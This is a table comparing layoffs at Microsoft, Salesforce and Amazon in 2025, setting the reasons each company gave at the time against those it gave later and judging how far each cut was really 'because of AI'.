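| Cut in 2025 | Size | Reason given at the time | Reason given later | Best-supported sense of "because of AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
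| Microsoft, May | About 6,000 | Organisational changes and fewer layers of management | Moving resources to areas of growth, with AI efficiency "not a predominant factor" | Reallocation |
| Microsoft, July | About 9,000 | Organisational changes, fewer managers, and simpler products and roles | The same as for May, plus Nadella's "enigma of success" | Reallocation, perhaps with some anticipation in sales |
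| Salesforce, customer support | About 4,000 | AI agents handled half of the conversations, so the company needed fewer people | Unfilled posts and redeployment, then a denial that AI had replaced the roles | Replacement, for part of the reduction |
| Amazon, October | About 14,000 | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy and more resources for the "biggest bets", with AI as a reason to move faster | Culture, and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" | Reallocation, probably with some anticipation |
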